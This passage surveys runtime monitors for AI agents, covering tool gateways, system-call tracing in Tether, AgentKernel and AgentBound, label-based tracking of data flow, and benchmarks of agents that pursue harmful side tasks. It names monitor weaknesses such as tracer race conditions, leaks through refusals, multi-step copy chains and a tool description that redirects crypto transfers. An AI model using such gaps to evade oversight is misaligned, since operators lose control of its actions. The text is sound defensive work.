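A monitor can prevent some leaks by deciding before it looks at anything secret. Let *r*(*q*, *s*) be the reply to request *q* when the protected records are in state *s*. The reply reveals nothing about those records if

*r*(*q*, *s*) = *r*(*q*, *s′*)

for every two possible states *s* and *s′*. A rule that refuses every path in a private directory meets this condition if the monitor applies it before checking whether the file exists. The time that the monitor takes to reply must not depend on the records either.

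The gateway can also hide which tools exist. Posta recommends removing forbidden tools from the list the agent receives and answering any call to them with "Unknown tool". "Access denied" would confirm that the tool exists. He also advises against a bare HTTP 403 error, because a client may respond by closing the connection, whereas an agent can read a structured error and try something else. *KAIJU* (2026) goes further by having the model write its plan before the gate checks it. A blocked step returns only a generic failure, so the model can't learn the policy from the gate's explanations.

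| Reply to a forbidden call | What an honest agent can do | What an attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| "Refunds over 100 euros need a manager's approval" | Ask the manager | The rule and its limit |
| "Access denied" | Report that it lacks permission | That the tool exists, if missing tools get a different reply |
| "Unknown tool" | Use another tool or report that this one is missing | Nothing about the tool, if no other source reveals it |
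| "Step failed" | Retry, or report an unexplained failure | Only that something prevented the step |

Hiding a tool works best when the agent should never need it. It gives little protection if the tool's name appears in a public registry or in the server's source code. Hiding records can also cause mistakes. If a gateway answers "not found" for a customer record that the agent isn't allowed to read, the agent may tell the customer that no account exists, or create a duplicate. When a user or manager can lift the restriction, the reply should include that, unless the reason for the refusal depends on secret data. The operator's log should always contain the real reason.

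Garfinkel prefers to avoid refusals where possible by giving a program its own copy of the sensitive resource. The program can then make its changes without affecting the original, and it doesn't encounter an error its developer never expected. GitHub's buffer similarly lets an agent propose changes while the real repository stays as it was. But the checks run after the agent has exited, so the agent may report a change as finished that the system later discards. The tool should therefore reply that the change is waiting for a check.

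## What is gained by checking both the tool call and the system calls beneath it?

GitHub's buffer can hold an agent's changes for a later check because each change arrives as a structured proposal. A shell command doesn't list its effects, so a gateway has to approve it before anyone knows what it will do. But a script must make a system call for every file it opens and every connection it starts, so the operating system has the information the gateway lacks. Several recent systems therefore check both the tool call and the system calls beneath it.

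### What each level misses

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, argue that neither check is enough alone. A malicious tool can pass an inspection of its arguments and then start another process that reads files outside its declared scope. A system-call monitor can catch that process, but it can't distinguish a file write that serves the user from one that an attacker's text has caused. Three tools show the difference:

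| What happens | Information in the tool call | Information in the system calls |
|---|---|---|
| `run_tests` starts a script that contacts an outside site | The name of the test suite | The new process and its connection |
| `write_file` saves an attacker's instructions in the user's notes | The text and the file name | A write to a permitted file |
| `share_item` shares a folder with a group | The names of the folder and group | A connection to the document service |

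A kernel monitor receives calls such as `open` and `connect`, but not the user's request or the session history. For this reason, *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for securing agents, recommends kernel monitoring as a backstop behind a gateway or similar check. It forbids vendors from claiming compliance based on kernel monitoring alone.

Translating a policy from one level to the other also takes work. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a system whose policies use simple permissions such as "read" and "write", which its developers had to map to Linux system calls. Some of these calls do almost the same thing, like `open` and `openat`, and others need different permissions depending on their arguments. A call missing from the map would be one of Garfinkel's indirect paths.

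The monitor must also work out which tool call caused which system call. AgentKernel gives each task its own process tree, so the kernel can apply separate limits to each task. Matching the calls is harder if a tool server handles many tool calls in one long-running process. When that process opens a file, the kernel has no record of which tool call caused this, so the operator may have to set one limit for the whole server.

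### Running the command before deciding

Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, is for agents that use a shell. It doesn't try to predict what a command will do. Sistla and colleagues describe the following procedure:

1. Tether runs the command in a disposable copy-on-write layer. The command can read the machine's files, but its changes go into the layer and the originals stay as they were.
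2. It records the command's system calls with `strace`, a standard Linux tracing program.
3. When the command tries to send data over the network, a local proxy holds the request. Tether checks everything the command has done so far, then forwards the request or drops it.
4. It translates the system calls into abstract actions. There are 11 of these, including read, copy, delete and upload.
5. A monitor checks the actions against the policy. If it allows all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise, it discards the layer.

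The real shell expands the variables and wildcards, so Tether avoids the problem that makes shell text hard to check in advance.

In the paper's example, an agent has access to `data/servers.csv`, a company's inventory. The user lets the agent read the inventory for local checks and upload status reports to GitHub, but doesn't want the inventory to leave the company. The agent runs three commands:

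1. It uploads `scratch/report.txt` to GitHub. Tether allows this.
2. It copies the inventory into `scratch/report.txt`. Tether allows this too.
3. It repeats the first command, character for character. Tether refuses.

A rule that examines each command separately can't tell the first upload from the second. Tether can, because it keeps a sensitivity label for every file and another for the agent's context, which is everything the model has read. Let *σ*(*f*) be the label of file *f* and *T* the label of the context. In a simplified version with two labels, Public and Sensitive, the main rules are:

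- When the agent reads *f*, *T* becomes max(*T*, *σ*(*f*)), the more sensitive of the two.
- When a command copies *f* to *g*, *σ*(*g*) becomes *σ*(*f*).
- The agent may upload *f* only if max(*T*, *σ*(*f*)) = Public.

The copy in step 2 makes the report Sensitive, so step 3 fails. The copy doesn't change *T*, because the copying program returns nothing to the model. The agent can therefore still upload other public files.

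Keeping a log of past commands is a less effective alternative. Sistla and colleagues compare Tether with Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services whose rules search such a log. One Dogwood rule can forbid uploading a file that someone copied directly from the inventory. If the agent makes the copy through a temporary file, the operator needs a second rule, and each further step needs another. With *m* kinds of copying operation and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns is

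*m* + *m*<sup>2</sup> + … + *m<sup>k</sup>*.

With three kinds of copying, it takes 120 patterns to cover every chain of up to four copies, and those patterns still miss a chain of five. A broad rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a report copied from a public template. With labels, one rule covers chains of any length.

The labels are conservative by design. If a script reads `a.txt` and then writes `b.txt`, Tether treats data as having moved from one to the other, even if the script wrote something unrelated. System calls show which files a process used but not what it did with the bytes in its memory.

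### How this differs from the old wrappers

Janus decided whether to allow each system call before it ran, and a refusal could leave the program running in a dangerous state. Tether waits until a command has run before deciding whether to keep its file changes. A refusal discards them all, so the agent isn't left with a half-finished installation. Engineers call this speculative execution, and Sistla and colleagues cite security systems from 2003 and 2006 that used it.

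Rashidi describes DeltaBox, which saves only the differences between an agent's successive states and can undo changes by restoring an earlier state in a few milliseconds. Sistla and colleagues, however, call the overhead of `strace` significant and write that it slowed their experiments, though they give no figure. They suggest replacing it with a faster tracer, such as one based on eBPF.

*ActPlane* (2026) gives some idea of how much Tether might slow tasks down if it used a faster tracer. ActPlane enforces agent policies through eBPF and reports that tasks took 1.9% to 8.4% longer. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it. Tether could still be slower than ActPlane, even with a faster tracer, because it also runs commands in a disposable layer and proves properties of its policies.

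Network requests are only partly speculative. Tether can hold a request, but a command often needs the reply before it can continue, so Tether has to send permitted requests while the command is still running. Suppose a script sends a customer a message that an order has shipped and then tries to edit a protected file. Tether can discard the script's local changes, including its record of the shipment, but the customer already has the message.

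Deciding after the command has run also creates a way to leak information through refusals. Under Tether, a script could read a private file and attempt a forbidden edit only if the file contains a certain word. The agent could then infer from a refusal that the word is there. Tether could contain this leak by keeping the label that the read added to the agent's context, even after discarding the command. The paper proves that a refused action leaves all labels unchanged, but it doesn't specify what happens to labels added by earlier permitted actions in the same command.

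### Does the tracer have Watson's races?

The tracer is probably vulnerable to race conditions. `strace` and the kernel read the file name from the process's memory separately. If the name changes between the two reads, the trace could show a public file while the kernel opens the inventory. Watson used the same race to put false command lines in sudo's log. Sistla and colleagues don't discuss this race.

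The damage would depend on whether the call changes a file or reads one. When a command changes a file, the changed file is in the disposable layer, where Tether could find it even if the trace has the wrong name. A read leaves nothing in the layer, so if the trace misses that a script has read the inventory, Tether may label the script's output Public and allow the upload. The tracer could prevent this by looking up which file the kernel actually opened, or by reading the name after the kernel has copied it, as Dileo recommends for eBPF tools. A faster tracer that still read the name too early would have the same flaw.

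The final check on the files is better protected. By then the command has finished, and Tether pauses any background processes it started, so they can't alter the layer between the check and the commit. But programs outside the sandbox are still running. If a colleague edits a file while the agent's command is working on its own copy, applying the agent's version could overwrite the colleague's changes. The paper describes no check for such conflicts.

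Like Janus, Tether has to keep its own copy of the kernel's state. It reconstructs from the trace which process holds which descriptor, including duplicates created by `dup2`, and it must follow data through pipes, links and several special calls for copying files. To test this tracking, the researchers generated random chains of file operations, carried out each one in different ways, and compared Tether's decisions and labels with the correct ones. They also had a model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past Tether in ten tasks. Early versions of Tether had gaps, including a failure to track hard links, which give one file a second name. The attacker's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. The repairs worked against that attacker, but the test didn't cover everything an agent could try, because a second model discarded any attempt that used methods outside Tether's scope.

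### What the benchmarks measured

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, called trajectories, from two benchmarks: MonitoringBenchHonest, which covers system administration, and LinuxArena, which covers software engineering in ten simulated production environments. The agent only does its assigned task in the benign trajectories, while in the adversarial ones it also pursues a harmful side task. The researchers ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same trajectories, using Claude Sonnet 5, first with its default rules and then with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

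| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | MonitoringBenchHonest: benign runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | LinuxArena: benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| Auto mode, default | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

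Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts because the command line didn't show what the scripts would do. This is the study's clearest evidence that checking system calls helps. On LinuxArena, however, auto mode with the added policy missed only two attacks and blocked about a third as many benign runs as Tether.

Of Tether's 74 false positives, 50 were edits to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, such as a change to the list of user accounts during a software installation. Another seven were requests to sites that the task didn't mention. An operator might want to stop some of these 57 actions anyway. The other 17 are harder to justify, because a command such as a text search over the whole disk had opened secret files along the way, and Tether treated them as if the agent had read them.

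The perfect score on attacks covers only trajectories in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. Sistla and colleagues excluded runs that they couldn't replay and runs with background processes, database queries or attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code written into a file the agent may edit. They estimate that 28.2% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% in LinuxArena require a judgement about content, which no monitor of this type can make. Auto mode might have caught some of the excluded attacks, so the selection favours Tether.

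Tether can apply a stricter policy that forbids background processes and databases. According to the paper, this lets it intercept another 36.3% of trajectories in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% in LinuxArena. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all the replayable trajectories or only some of them. The paper also gives no false-positive rate for the stricter policy. The policy would stop legitimate database queries as readily as attacks, so it would be unusable for an agent that works with a database all day.

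The researchers also refined their policy on recorded benchmark runs. A language model proposed rules and the researchers tested them on those runs, repeating this until the policy no longer blocked too many benign ones. They set the file labels and the permitted sites from each main task's description, without using the side tasks. Even so, a policy tuned on a benchmark will usually do worse on new work. The 199 attacks in MonitoringBenchHonest also come from only four side tasks, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number.

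Tether also has mathematical proofs. The researchers wrote its policy in Lean, which Agenra also uses, and proved seven properties of it. One is that Secret data never leaves the local network, whatever sequence of allowed actions the agent performs. The proofs start from the abstract actions, so they don't cover the translation from system calls. For example, an early version failed to track hard links, so the real file could go out under the wrong label while a proof about correctly identified copies remained valid.

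### From one tool call to a set of kernel limits

AgentKernel sets its limits before the tool starts. It first uses fast rules to compare the tool call with the agent's permissions and the tool's declared needs. If a case is unclear or the stakes are high, it uses a language model to check whether the action fits the user's goal, and may refer the case to a person. It then lists the files and network destinations that this one call requires and installs the list in the kernel through eBPF. Every process the tool starts inherits the same limits.

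Permissions from different sources can only narrow the list. If *S*<sub>dev</sub> is what the developer declared, *S*<sub>ops</sub> what the operator granted and *S*<sub>ctx</sub> what the current context permits, the agent gets

*S*<sub>eff</sub> = *S*<sub>dev</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ops</sub> ∩ *S*<sub>ctx</sub>.

An operator who grants too much by mistake therefore can't exceed what the developer declared.

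Checking both would help with tools that do more than their schema suggests. If `preview_file` secretly uploads each file to another company, the kernel would block the connection because the call doesn't need it. A fixed sandbox could also block the connection, but it would have to allow access to every file the tool might need, while AgentKernel can limit access to the file named in the current call. After the tool finishes, AgentKernel also compares the recorded actions with the agent's plan, which can expose an extra step or one the model reported but didn't take.

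Zou and colleagues claim that no process started by a tool can make a system call outside the permitted set, however malicious its code. They argue this from the design and acknowledge that they haven't verified it mechanically. The claim depends on the host kernel working correctly and on the agent having no other route to its tools and storage. They also describe a guardian program that pauses a process once it breaks the rules. If the kernel hook doesn't itself refuse the call, a short message may leave the machine before the process stops.

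AgentKernel may also allow the second upload in Tether's example. Both uploads need the same file and destination, so a list made from the command alone would be the same for both. AgentKernel tracks where data comes from, which can affect the list, but the labels it describes belong to entries in the agent's memory. To refuse the second upload, it would also need to detect that a shell command had changed the report's contents.

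### Confining the tool server

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) is simpler because it limits a whole MCP server and doesn't inspect individual tool calls or system calls. It borrows its permission model from Android, where an app has to declare which parts of the phone it needs. A server's developer declares general needs, such as reading files or using the network. The user then approves specific directories and sites, and AgentBound starts the server in a Docker container that can access only those.

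The researchers tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. By their account, it stopped the attacks from eight servers, failed against five, and stopped some of the attacks from the last one. For example, it blocked a map server that tried to contact an attacker's address, but not a clock server whose description told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another account. The clock server's attack used a different, legitimate server to make an ordinary transfer through a permitted connection. A gateway with a rule on the recipient's account could have stopped that transfer, which is a good reason to have both checks.

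According to the paper's summary, AgentBound prevents every attack that targets system resources and exceeds the permitted limits. This is close to true by definition, so the count of servers is more informative. Running a server in the container added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to its startup and, on average, less than a millisecond to each operation afterwards.

Writing a declaration for every server would be tedious, so a language model drafts them from the source code. The paper reports that 80.9% of the drafts sent to developers were correct, but most developers didn't reply, so that figure is based on only 17 acceptances and four rejections out of 96 drafts. A comparison with declarations the researchers wrote themselves is stronger evidence. The model's list matched theirs exactly for 28 of 48 servers and differed by one permission for another 14.

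Two details of the implementation weaken the network limit. AgentBound looks up the IP addresses of the approved sites at the start and allows connections to those addresses. Many unrelated sites can share an address, so the server may be able to reach some that the user never approved. AgentBound also installs the server's software before it turns on the network restrictions. Software packages can run code during installation, so a malicious one could send out any files already in the container. The operator could avoid this by preparing the software in a separate container with no private data.

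AgentBound can't distinguish the two uploads in Tether's example either, because its limits apply to each server, not each call. An operator who wants that distinction needs a system that tracks data between calls, and has to accept its false positives. An operator who mainly worries about badly written or malicious tool servers can get much of the benefit from a container. Published results don't allow a closer ranking, because the evaluations of Tether and AgentBound share no attacks, and Rashidi finds that researchers test isolation and access-control systems against attackers but almost never against each other on the same benchmark.

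### Services that the operator doesn't run

All these systems lose track of an action when a request reaches someone else's computer. For `share_item`, the system calls show only a connection to the document service. Tether's proxy can record the contents of unencrypted web requests, but it decrypts encrypted ones only for the sites that the researchers simulated. A company could set up a proxy that decrypts the rest, but the `share_item` request would contain only the item and group names that the gateway already had.

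A trace of the agent's command can miss activity on the operator's own machine as well as across the internet. When the command queries a local database, the trace shows only a connection to it, because a separate program reads the records. Tether would need a model of each query to label the data correctly, and the researchers leave that to future work.

Tether can still control what the agent sends to an outside service. Zhou and Zhang treat sending data out as a separate permission from reading it. An assistant that may read a set of records can summarize them on the company's machine, but using a hosted service for the same job discloses the records to another organization. Tether's labels can allow the local summary and block the upload, whichever command the agent uses. Once the service has the records, the operator must rely on the provider's controls.

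Discarding a disposable layer also can't reverse anything outside the machine. Steinder and Franke recommend that the platform sort tool calls into reversible, compensable and irreversible ones, and require higher authorization for the irreversible ones. A compensable action can't be undone, but a second action can make up for it, as a refund does for a payment. The gateway has to classify the call before forwarding it, using the tool's name and arguments and what the operator knows about the service. The kernel can't do this, because requests for a draft invoice and for an irreversible payment may use the same system calls.
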